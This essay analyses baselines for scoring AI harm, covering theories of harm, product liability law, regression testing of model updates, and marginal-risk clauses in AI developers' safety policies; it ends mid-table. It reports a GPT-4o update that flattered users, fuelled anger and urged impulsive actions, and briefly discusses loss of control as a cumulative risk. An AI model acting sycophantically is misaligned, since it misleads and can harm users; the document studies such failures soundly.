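Suppose the company promises a user a free check-up and then doesn't provide it. She is as healthy as she was before the promise, and as she would have been without it. An entitlement baseline compares her welfare with what it would have been if she had received the check-up. If the check-up would have raised her welfare from 70 to 80, the broken promise harmed her by 10 on this baseline.

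Feinberg needed a baseline of this kind for one of his own examples, in which a negligent doctor improves her patient's condition, but by less than she should have. The patient is presumably also better off than if she had not treated him. Feinberg still thought that she harmed him, and he saw that this judgment requires a comparison with how the patient would have fared if she had done her duty.

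Immerman considers a similar account, on which you harm someone if you leave them worse off than if you had done the moral minimum, which is to meet your obligations and do nothing more. It is most plausible in cases of neglect. Suppose a man neglects his dog, but would otherwise have beaten it. The plain counterfactual account implies that the neglect benefited the dog. The moral-minimum account implies that it harmed the dog, because the dog was worse off than if he had given it the care he owed it.

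But the account also fails to count some harms. If an angry dog attacks Immerman's toddler and he stops it by throwing a rock that injures its shoulder, he does what a parent ought to do, so by this standard he didn't harm the dog. The injury suggests that he did. Immerman adds that a police officer who says "I didn't do anything to him" is denying harm, while one who says he was just doing what he was supposed to is offering an excuse. He concludes that harm and obligation are independent, and that neglect can be very wrong without being a harm.

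Breaking a promise need not do harm on this view either. In Immerman's example, he promises his spouse to do something nice for his in-laws and falls a little short, but the in-laws still end up better off. A defender of entitlements could reply that he made the promise to his spouse, so he owed the in-laws nothing. The check-up is a harder case because the company promised it to the patient herself. Perry holds that breaking a contract violates a right but doesn't always do harm. It may do harm if the patient relied on the promise, for instance by turning down another appointment.

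Perry and Immerman seem right about the word "harm". If a scorer used only an entitlement baseline, an AI system that injured someone while meeting every duty would score zero. But the patient who did not get her check-up still has a complaint that no before-and-after comparison will show, and a court may have to decide what it is worth.

### Two legal tests for a defective product

Product liability law makes companies pay for injuries that defective products cause, so courts need a test for defects. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets a normative test, under which a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is "entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the needs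 of the intended users and the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after release.

A product is not defective solely because a better one, including an update, is already on the market or arrives later. A person injured by the new version of the health assistant therefore can't prove a defect merely by showing that it injures 30 people per 10,000 while the old version injured 20. The old figure could still count as evidence of what users may expect, as could the company's promise. The rule also doesn't let a company stop maintaining its product. Companies can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after release, but not if the defect was due to a lack of safety updates that were within the manufacturer's control.

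American courts, by contrast, mostly compare a product with an alternative design. Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, describe the test in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law that they helped to draft. Under that test, a design is defective if the manufacturer could have adopted a safer alternative and its failure to do so "renders the product not reasonably safe". They report that in the overwhelming majority of states, a claim reaches a jury only if the injured person offers plausible proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the injury. They have an obvious interest in the success of their test, but they support this finding with a review of a decade of cases.

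In product liability law, the alternative design is a baseline based on what the manufacturer could reasonably have done at an acceptable cost, not simply on what would have happened. According to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*, the design need not have been on sale, as long as an expert testifies that the manufacturer could reasonably have adopted it at the time. An industry therefore can't protect itself by selling equally dangerous products.

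For the health assistant, the old version would be useful evidence of a safer design. The company could reply that the new version answers many more questions, or that the old one cost ten times as much to run. Even if that reply failed, an injured user would have to show that the old version would not have injured her, and a difference of 10 in 10,000 does not establish that. The European directive also requires the defect to have caused the damage, but a court must presume causation if it is excessively difficult to prove, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

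The two tests differ most when nobody can make a safer version. Suppose every possible health chatbot injures at least 30 users in 10,000. A claimant in most American states would need to show a safer design, and there would be none. Twerski and Henderson distinguish this *marginal* comparison, between a product and a safer version of it, from an *aggregate* one, in which a court would weigh the whole category's risks against its usefulness. They say that American courts have never imposed liability on a whole category. The *Restatement* leaves room for an exception where a product is extremely dangerous and has almost no use. The European test is closer to an absolute standard, because a court could find that people were entitled to expect fewer than 30 injuries per 10,000 users, even if that meant having no chatbot at all.

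Twerski and Henderson object to tests based on consumer expectations. They argue that without a better design to compare the product with, jurors rely on their own experience, and the verdict may depend on "the jury's whim". A manufacturer might have to pay for an accident that no affordable redesign would have prevented. They criticize the American version of the test, but a European court must also decide what people are entitled to expect from a new kind of product.

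The consumer expectations test works better for familiar products. FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts* quotes a California court that reserved it for cases where users' everyday experience shows that a design fell below minimum safety assumptions. In such cases, the claimant doesn't have to show that a safer design existed. Most people know roughly how safe a ladder should be, but few have a settled view on how often a chatbot may miss a heart attack, so comparing the chatbot with an actual alternative is probably more reliable for now. The National Law Review reports that two senators introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products, so American courts may soon have more occasion to make such comparisons.

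### How to gain from a poor baseline

Whoever sets the baseline can make a product look better without improving it. If the company bought the phone line and closed it, the assistant's users would all have had no help without the assistant. The baseline would rise from 62 injuries to 80, and the number of injuries the assistant seemed to prevent would rise from 32 to 50, although the same 30 people would still be injured.

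A company can also let people come to depend on its product. Suppose a hospital dismisses its night staff because the assistant answers patients' questions. Switching the assistant off would then be a disaster, as in the example of the car on the winding road, but here the company helped create the danger. Every later version will look good compared with no assistant, even if it is much worse than the night staff were.

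Expectations can be manipulated too. Twerski and Henderson note that if a danger is fairly obvious, a jury could decide that even a terrible accident didn't violate anyone's expectations. A company might therefore benefit from having a bad enough reputation. The phrase "entitled to expect" gives some protection, because people can be entitled to more than they have learned to expect. The directive makes labelling and instructions relevant, so an honest warning can help the company. But the company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

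Critics can also cheat by choosing an unrealistic baseline. If they compare the assistant with a specialist who is always available and never wrong, they will find that it harms a great many people. The American requirement that an alternative design be *reasonable* is a sensible check on this, since it excludes alternatives that nobody could have built or paid for.

No single party should have the final say on the comparison. The company knows its product best but profits from a lenient one. Injured users know what happened to them, but not what was feasible. A regulator is better placed to choose for a whole population, provided it publishes the choice and its reasons before the results come in. But a health authority that has spent heavily on the assistant also has a motive to choose a lenient comparison.

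### A defensible choice

Immerman gives three conditions for a good baseline. It should hold external factors constant, replace the event with something neutral, and allow for cases where harming someone and violating an obligation don't coincide. He thinks only something like his own baseline, in which the agent does nothing to the person, meets all three.

The first condition applies to nearly any score. If the assistant's users are younger than the phone line's callers, a difference in injuries may be due to age. The second is more useful for judging whether a product does harm than for deciding which product to release. A company choosing between the two versions has to compare them, even though the old version injured 20 people and so isn't neutral. The third is a reason to keep entitlement out of a harm score, but not for a regulator to ignore what patients are owed.

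To guard against cheating, the scorer should fix the baseline before seeing the results, and the company under assessment should not be able to move it. If the baseline has already moved, as with the closed phone line, the scorer should also show the figure from before the change. The baseline should also be possible to measure, or at least estimate. The figure of 62, for example, depends on what users would have done without the assistant. A survey could estimate that, although people are not always right about it.

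More than one baseline will often meet these conditions, because people use harm scores to answer different questions. Perry defends a historical account of harm, but he thinks courts should often set *compensation* by what would have happened without the wrong. Similarly, a patient choosing tonight between the assistant and the phone line needs the phone line's 50 as the baseline, while a court hearing a claim about the broken promise needs the 20.

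Reporting several baselines also shows when the choice matters. An assistant with 8 injuries per 10,000 would do better than every figure considered here, including the health authority's tolerable level of 10, and one with 90 would do worse than all of them. Readers would need to settle which comparison was right only if the assistant did better than some figures and worse than others, as it would with 30.

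However, a longer list of baselines gives everyone more figures to quote selectively. A regulator can limit this by stating in advance which baseline decides whether the company must withdraw the assistant, and publishing the others beside it. If the deciding figure is the phone line's 50, the patient who was promised a rate of 20 can at least see that the regulator knew about the promise and chose not to enforce it.

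## Judging a new version against the old one

When a company updates an AI system, the most convenient baseline is the version being replaced. That version has a record, people are used to it, and the company can usually still run it. Software engineers call anything an update makes worse a "regression". An update can reduce an AI system's average error and still cause regressions for particular people, so a scorer has to look at individual cases as well as the average.

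### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured negative flips in programs that label photographs:

Negative flip rate = number of negative flips ÷ number of test cases

A positive flip is the reverse, an old mistake that the new version corrects. The change in average error depends only on the difference between the two:

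New error rate − old error rate = negative flip rate − positive flip rate

Yan and colleagues compared two networks with the same design, trained on the same images from different random starting points. Each labelled 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If each network was right on half of the images where they differed, replacing one with the other would give a negative flip rate of 5.2% and no change in accuracy. The rate was still 3% when a far more accurate network replaced a much older one.

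The figure depends on the denominator. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the cases that the old version got right, which changes the figure from 5.2% of all cases to 6.6%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also divides by the new version's error rate to find what share of that version's errors the update introduced, which gives 24%. All three figures describe the same flips, so a company that reports only one should say which it is.

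Sheng and Lu studied six updates to small language models, with average gains in accuracy of 4 to 29 percentage points. One old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor answered "howler monkey". On one set of programming tasks, the old models solved 121 to 296 tasks, and the new models failed 17 to 40 of those.

A new mistake may do more damage than an old one because people have learned what they can rely on. A nurse who knows that an assistant has always been right about a certain drug may have stopped checking its answers. But the patients whom an update would help matter as much as those it would hurt, and preventing negative flips (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) can mean that fewer patients are helped. Yan and colleagues trained a new network to stay close to the old one's outputs, especially where the old one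 was right. This cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the error rate only from 30.29% to 30.47%. However, the same figures imply that positive flips fell from about 6.4% to 2.1%, so the new network corrected far fewer of the old one's mistakes.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a stricter approach that caps the negative flip rate, possibly at zero. A cap of zero would block an update that corrected a thousand errors and introduced one. Yan and colleagues note that a developer can always reach a rate of zero by copying the old model.

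### How many people the update injured

The health assistant injured 20 of every 10,000 users before its update and 30 after it. If the same 10,000 people could have used either version, the number of people the update newly injured depends on how many would have been injured whichever version they used.

| Injured with either version | Newly injured | Spared by the update | Total injured with the new version |
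|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

The update therefore newly injured between 10 and 30 people. A medical trial could not narrow this range without further assumptions, but a developer can, because it can give the same question to both versions. If it has kept its users' questions, with their permission, it can run the old version on them and ask doctors to mark the dangerous answers from each version.

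This comparison shows what advice each version would have given, but not what would have happened to the patient. Someone still has to judge whether she would have followed the other advice and how her illness would have developed. The method also works best for single questions. In a longer conversation, the user's second message responds to the first answer, so testing the old version would soon require replies that the user never wrote.

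The overlap also affects how strong the evidence is that the new version is worse. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends an exact one-sided McNemar test, which ignores cases where both versions had the same result and tests whether negative flips outnumber positive ones by more than chance would explain. Injuries rise from 20 to 30 in both the first and last rows of the table. In the first row, all ten flips are negative. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, the chance of that would be 1 in 1,024, so the rise is strong evidence that the new version is worse. In the last row, 30 of the 50 flips are negative. Chance alone would produce at least that many about 10% of the time, so the evidence is weak.

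### Answers that vary by chance

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same version may give a patient good advice one day and bad advice the next. Suppose both versions answer a question safely 90% of the time. A single run of each will show a negative flip in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of comparisons, even though the new version is no less safe than the old one.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked four small language models 2,000 exam questions ten times each. A question counted as changed only if the old and new scores differed by more than random variation would explain. When Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 3, average accuracy rose by 1.6 points, with scores reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. The new version improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, so a physics student who upgraded because of the higher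 average would have made a mistake. In a second pair of models, the average rose by 2.8 points while scores got worse on 12.7% of the questions, but Cacioli found that shuffling the version labels could produce that many declines by chance.

For the Llama pair, Cacioli also tried the usual shortcut of running each version once with the randomness switched off. Of the 329 questions that seemed to change, 83 had not changed reliably. The shortcut missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed.

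Randomness makes the overlap harder to define. Suppose the old version answers a question safely 90% of the time and the new one 80%. If their random choices are independent, there is a negative flip 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.2) and a positive flip 8% of the time (0.1 × 0.8). *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) proposes giving both models the same source of randomness. In its experiments, this reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75%. If the shared randomness made the answers match as often as possible, there would be a negative flip 10% of the time and never a positive one.

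Both pairs of figures fit the same two versions, and no experiment can show which random choices the old version would have made for a particular user. But the difference is 10 points in both cases, so a scorer can report how much the update changed the chance of a bad answer to each question. Similarly, one can give Bob an expected shortfall without knowing what Ann would have done instead of throwing the stone. The changes for individual questions still reveal regressions that the overall average hides.

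A company could also keep both versions and send each question to whichever is more likely to get it right. Sheng and Lu tried sending the old model the 10% of questions that seemed most at risk. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one case. The other cases they discuss showed no clear gain, because the old model also gets some questions wrong that the new one would have got right.

### Updates that passed their tests

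On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April.

Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, and user approval was a poor substitute for a test that did. OpenAI thinks that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped cause the problem, since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

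An absolute standard might have caught this. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy regardless of how the previous version behaved. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the update clearly went against the spec. But a written standard can't prevent bad behaviour unless someone tests models against it. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when the user tests look good.

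A service can also deteriorate without a new model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025. One of them sent requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got many bad answers. A rate per request therefore gives little idea of how many people a fault reached or how badly it affected each one.

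Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began complaining in early August, but their reports looked like ordinary variation. The company's privacy controls also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Those limits would also make it harder to rerun real questions through two versions.

Users of Claude Code complained again in 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the cause was three changes to the product around the model, not a change to the model itself. On 4 March, according to LeadDev, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster, a trade-off it later called a mistake. A change on 26 March was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once after a long pause. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that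 a bug made this happen at every turn, so Claude seemed "forgetful and repetitive". On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to be less wordy, which made the code worse, and removed it four days later. Anthropic admits that neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first.

Testing the old model against the new one would have found no difference in this case, because they were the same model. Evaluators have to compare complete products, with the settings and instructions that users get.

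### What a rollback restores

Restoring the old version removes any shortfall relative to it by definition, but that doesn't make it acceptable. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the case, describes the restored model as "more balanced" and adds that further fixes were in testing. In its later account, OpenAI says it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. The company had good reason to prefer the earlier version, but neither statement gives a measure of how sycophantic that version was. Similarly, if the health company withdrew its update, injuries would fall from 30 to 20, still twice what the health authority tolerates.

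A rollback is still usually a sensible first step, because people know how the old version behaves and a hurried fix may cause new flips. But it doesn't undo what has already happened, so a user who left his job on the update's advice would still be out of work.

Withdrawing a version can also harm people who valued it. Suppose a woman with diabetes has planned her meals with an assistant for a year, and its replacement plans them badly. Both comparative accounts count this as harm, but the non-comparative account does only if she becomes ill or distressed. Her loss has the same form as a negative flip, so someone who counts flips against an update should count her loss against the withdrawal.

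The case is weaker for users who liked the sycophantic GPT-4o, because people can enjoy a model that is bad for them. Someone who misses its flattery may be better off without it, unless well-being is just getting what one wants. These users also had only a few days to grow attached to it. OpenAI's statements include no estimate of what they lost in the rollback. In other cases, a company could reduce the loss by announcing a withdrawal early and keeping the old version available temporarily, but it can hardly do that with a version it considers dangerous.

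### No worse by more than a margin

Companies often want to release a version that is cheaper or faster but not necessarily safer. They need to show that the new version isn't much worse than the old one. Drug researchers use non-inferiority tests for this, and *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) applies the idea to updates of medical AI. The tester first chooses a margin, which is the largest loss they will accept. The new version passes only if the data rule out a greater loss.

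Suppose the margin for the health assistant is 5 extra injuries per 10,000 users, and the company tests three possible updates.

| Estimated change in injuries | Range consistent with the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 more | 3 fewer to 7 more | Fails |
| 3 more | 2 more to 4 more | Passes |
| 10 more | 6 more to 14 more | Fails |

The first update may be no worse than the old version, but the test was too small to rule out 7 extra injuries. The second is almost certainly worse, but it passes because the loss is within the margin. The burden of proof is on the company, which has to collect enough data to rule out a large loss. The McNemar test starts from the opposite assumption, that nothing got worse, so a company that ran it on a handful of cases would probably find no significant regression.

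Statistics can't justify the margin. A margin of five extra injuries per 10,000 users would allow 500 among a million, and someone has to decide whether a cheaper or faster service is worth that. The decision is harder when there are several measures. Feng and colleagues' rule accepts an update if it is non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one, so a gain on one measure can make up for a limited loss on another.

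### Comparing without knowing the right answers

These tests require someone to know which answers were right. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compare an AI system with the process it would replace without knowing which answers were right. Its example is an organisation where two people score each application, and a third steps in if the scores differ too much. The organisation is considering replacing one scorer with a language model but has no record of which past scores were correct.

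Chen and colleagues treat marginal risk as a list of separate quantities, including safety, fairness, privacy and cost. Their MARIA framework relies on indirect comparisons because nobody can directly measure the risk of either the old process or the new system. Testers can compare predictability, meaning how consistently each system answers a repeated or reworded question. They can compare capability, using benchmark scores or agreement with human reviewers. They can also have the systems compete in games, such as one in which each tries to change the other's beliefs. One system counts as better only if it is no worse on any chosen dimension and better on at least one. If neither system meets that standard, the two are incomparable.

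Predictable behavior and agreement with human reviewers can be misleading evidence of safety. A chatbot that told everyone with chest pain to rest would be perfectly predictable but dangerous. If human reviewers share a prejudice, a language model with the same prejudice will look safe because it agrees with them. Chen and colleagues assume that the existing process carries a tolerable risk, though they grant that it may be inconsistent or biased and that people often accept it because it has not failed badly yet.

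Supporters of judging an AI system against the process it would replace have one best argument, which is that refusing to use the system leaves the organisation with the old process, whose errors are just as unmeasured. They also suggest saving expert checks for critical cases where the human and the machine disagree. That is a good use of scarce experts, but a few checks should go to cases where the two agree, because nothing else would reveal a mistake they share.

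In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that "no worse than baseline" is a weaker argument for safety than engineers traditionally make. They add that many AI applications depend on a model that another company can update outside the application owner's control. A hospital could show in March that its assistant is no worse than its nurses, but that result might not hold in April if the company has changed the model.

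### Ten small steps

Small permitted losses add up when the baseline moves with each release. Suppose a regulator allows each update to raise the injury rate by at most 5% compared with the version before it. If ten updates in a row use the whole allowance, the rate is multiplied by

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

and ends 63% above the start. With a fixed baseline, the limit would stay at 5% above the first version.

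| Updates so far | Highest rate allowed, rolling baseline | Highest rate allowed, fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 21 | 21 |
| 5 | 25.5 | 21 |
| 10 | 32.6 | 21 |
| 15 | 41.6 | 21 |

The tenth update adds fewer than two injuries per 10,000 users, so it looks no more alarming than the first. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about its first year, and at that pace ten would take roughly two years.

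Real updates also bring improvements, so the rate drifts upward only if the losses outweigh the gains. That could happen if a developer repeatedly accepts slightly more risk to cut costs, or submits so many versions that some bad ones pass by luck. It could also happen across an industry if each company compares itself with its rivals' latest products. Feng and colleagues mention another motive, that competitors find it hard to compare their products with a changing benchmark.

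Medical statisticians call this gradual decline "bio-creep". Feng and colleagues simulated it with a series of updates that each lost some accuracy on one measure and gained half as much on another, with the two measures switching roles from one update to the next. A policy that compared each update only with the latest version kept approving them, and by the end both measures were significantly worse than at the start.

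Comparing every update with the first version prevents that decline but allows a different one. If a later version of the health assistant reduced injuries to 8, the next could return to 21 and still pass. Feng and colleagues simulated versions that first improved and then alternately worsened and improved, and found that this policy did about as badly as approving every update.

Feng and colleagues propose testing each update against every version approved so far. Under a 5% allowance, once an assistant had got down to 8 injuries, no later version could exceed 8.4. This controlled bio-creep in the simulations, but it is strict and can delay useful changes. In the simulation with alternating versions, comparing only with the latest version gave the best average performance, because that policy used a less demanding statistical test. Feng and colleagues also offer a looser version of their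 policy for regulators who can tolerate occasional drops as long as the product improves overall.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such safeguards hold only if the data keep the same pattern. If the assistant's users get older, injuries may rise from 20 to 24 even if the update is not at fault. A developer that has kept the first version can run it on current cases to see whether it would now do worse too.

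Medical device law can also allow a rolling baseline. In the United States, a company can bring many kinds of devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, which may have reached the market the same way. Feng and colleagues describe ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. It detected 87% of blockages and correctly cleared 89% of the scans without one. If a rule let each successor's detection rate fall by up to 5 percentage points, provided that it correctly cleared slightly more of the healthy scans, the rate could fall from 87% to 67% in four steps. This decline is hypothetical, and regulators can refuse a device that compares poorly. Researchers would have to test successive AI devices on the same scans to find out whether performance has actually declined along such chains.

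## Added risk and total risk in AI developers' safety policies

An AI developer can compare a new model with its competitors' models as well as with its own previous version. The comparison matters most for catastrophic harms, such as a terrorist group using a model to make a biological weapon. The largest developers have published safety policies that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they apply to models with those abilities. Some of these policies allow a developer to weaken its safeguards if a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones.

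These policies distinguish marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a baseline, from absolute risk, which is the total. Suppose a group with little training has a 5% chance of making a dangerous virus with a new model's help. The risk the model adds depends on what the group would otherwise have used.

| What the group would otherwise use | Chance of success | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
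| No AI | 1% | 4 points |
| The best models of 2023 | 1.5% | 3.5 points |
| The developer's last model | 3% | 2 points |
| A competitor's current model | 4.5% | 0.5 points |

The absolute risk is 5% in every row. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list all four baselines, along with human performance on the same task. They think marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk. A tester can give the same task to people with and without the model and compare the results. The absolute probability of a catastrophe is much harder to estimate, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances.

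The idea of added risk gained ground among AI researchers in 2024, during a dispute about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer of such a model can't withdraw it or stop people from removing its safeguards, so critics feared that these models would help people make weapons. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that researchers should ask how much risk these models add beyond existing technology, such as search engines. The question is sensible because a model that only repeats a library book adds little danger. However, a baseline made of competitors' models rises every few months, much faster than one made of library books.

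### Before and after modern AI

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide baselines by whether they include modern AI. A pre-AI baseline excludes it, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. In the virus example, the new model adds 3.5 or 4 points measured against a pre-AI baseline and 0.5 against a post-AI one.

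Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. They warn that with a post-AI baseline, each new model may look safe enough while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. A rolling baseline allows the same drift when one company updates its own product, but with a post-AI baseline any company can move the baseline for all the others. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

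A score measured against a pre-AI baseline describes how dangerous the technology is, but it is a poor guide to the effect of one more release. If a dozen available models already give the group a 5% chance, a thirteenth with the same abilities still scores 4 points, even though blocking it might change nothing. The baseline will also become harder to measure, because testers will struggle to find people who work as they would have in 2023.

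Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses a fixed baseline for its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches that threshold if it lets a well-resourced team do what would "otherwise" require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote defines "otherwise" as a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a competitor's release can't make an Anthropic model seem less capable by this test.

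Anthropic's threshold for the automation of AI research combines two comparisons. One way to reach it is for AI progress to run at double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without such help. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools doubled it again. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been, but no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the earlier trend may just be continuing. That is reasonable for a test meant to detect runaway acceleration. However, progress would double as soon as the shortage ended, so a developer that waited for the threshold might have little time to react.

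### Clauses about competitors

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Developer | Date of the policy | What the policy allows or considers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
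| OpenAI | April 2025 | Could adjust its safeguards if another developer's highly capable model lacks comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | May adjust security if publicly available models with similar abilities have weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | Treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
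| Amazon | February 2025 | Considers help beyond what public research and existing tools provide, which might include other models |

If two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither model is critical under Meta's test. The plain counterfactual account has the same weakness in the case of the two bullets. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

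OpenAI's clause has the most detailed conditions. Its *Preparedness Framework* ranks dangerous abilities as High or Critical and has a section on marginal risk. As quoted by Williams and colleagues, the section requires OpenAI to confirm rigorously that a competitor has a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own safeguards in that capability area if it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor, and share information to support its claim. When the policy came out, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one.

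The condition about staying more protective prevents OpenAI from matching the least careful developer, but allows it to come close. Suppose a competitor's filters block 50% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's block 99%. OpenAI could weaken its filters to block only 51% and still meet that condition. The requirement not to increase overall risk would have to rule out such a drop, but OpenAI does not define a "meaningful" increase. Anthropic's May 2025 clause was similarly vague because it relied on the added risk being "small".

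OpenAI has continued to use this framework while revising it. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices meet Californian and European rules, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The company was rewriting the framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In September, OpenAI designated a model as Critical in cybersecurity for the first time, still under the existing rules (*Path to Astra*). OpenAI's safety announcements between 7 October and 9 November did not include a new framework, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company gave another model the same rating on 5 November.

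Google DeepMind has moved partly in the other direction. In its February 2025 policy, the company said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but still describes some safeguards as having limited social value unless the whole industry applies them. It also kept the provision on security, which covers the theft of a model's weights, the numbers set in training that are needed to run the model.

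Comparing a model with its competitors is most convincing when the risk is theft. If an equally capable model is free to download, a thief gains little by stealing another, so the developer might do better to spend its security budget elsewhere. Williams and colleagues read Commitment 6 of the European Union's Code of Practice, which guides providers of general-purpose AI in complying with the AI Act, as permitting companies to assess security risks relative to open models. They find it less clear whether the Code permits the same for safety risks, such as harmful answers. One of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code, so the Code is probably ambiguous on this point.

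### What a developer would have to show

A developer has to establish three things to justify weaker safeguards by pointing to a competitor. Williams and colleagues found that companies don't explain in their frameworks how they would do this.

The developer must first show that the competitor's model has the dangerous ability, which is difficult even for its own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't yet tell whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. For a competitor's model, a developer may have to rely on published results that are incomplete, come from different tests or exaggerate the model's performance. If it overestimates the competitor's model, it may lower its own safeguards without good reason. Some companies have tested each other's models, which helps, but the frameworks don't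 require such tests.

The developer must then show that the competitor's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret for commercial or security reasons, and an outsider can't always detect them by questioning the model. Different techniques can also provide equal protection. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI said, in an essay of 30 November 2026, that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A developer in that position could not honestly use OpenAI's clause, which requires rigorous confirmation. Open-weight models are easier to assess because anyone can download and test them.

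The hardest task is to show that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues identify conditions that would have to hold:

- Attackers know about the competitor's dangerous model. They may instead use a famous product and never learn that a less familiar one would help them more.
- They can switch to it easily. Someone who can use a chatbot may not be able to set up an open-weight model on their own computers.
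- They gain nothing by using two dangerous models together. Williams and colleagues consider this condition unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths.

Accidents depend much more on how many people use each product. Suppose a health assistant with a million users injures 20 of every 10,000 of them, while a competitor's assistant injures 30. If the first company weakens its safeguards until it matches the competitor, its assistant will injure 1,000 more of its own users, even though it is no more dangerous than the competitor's.

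Closing the better assistant would also cause 1,000 extra injuries if all its users moved to the worse one. The comparison with the competitor is therefore a reason to keep the better assistant open, but not a reason to make it worse. People who argue from marginal risk can easily confuse these two decisions, because both involve a company that would be stricter than its competitor. Each decision should be judged by the difference it would make.

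### Three developers at 1% each

Williams and colleagues use loss of control as their example of a risk that adds up. This means that people can no longer stop or correct an AI system. They suggest that if one model carries a 1% chance of such an event, a second model like it could double the probability. The exact figure depends on whether the risks are independent. If each of n developers poses an independent 1% risk,

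Total risk = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Number of developers | Total risk | Added by the last developer |
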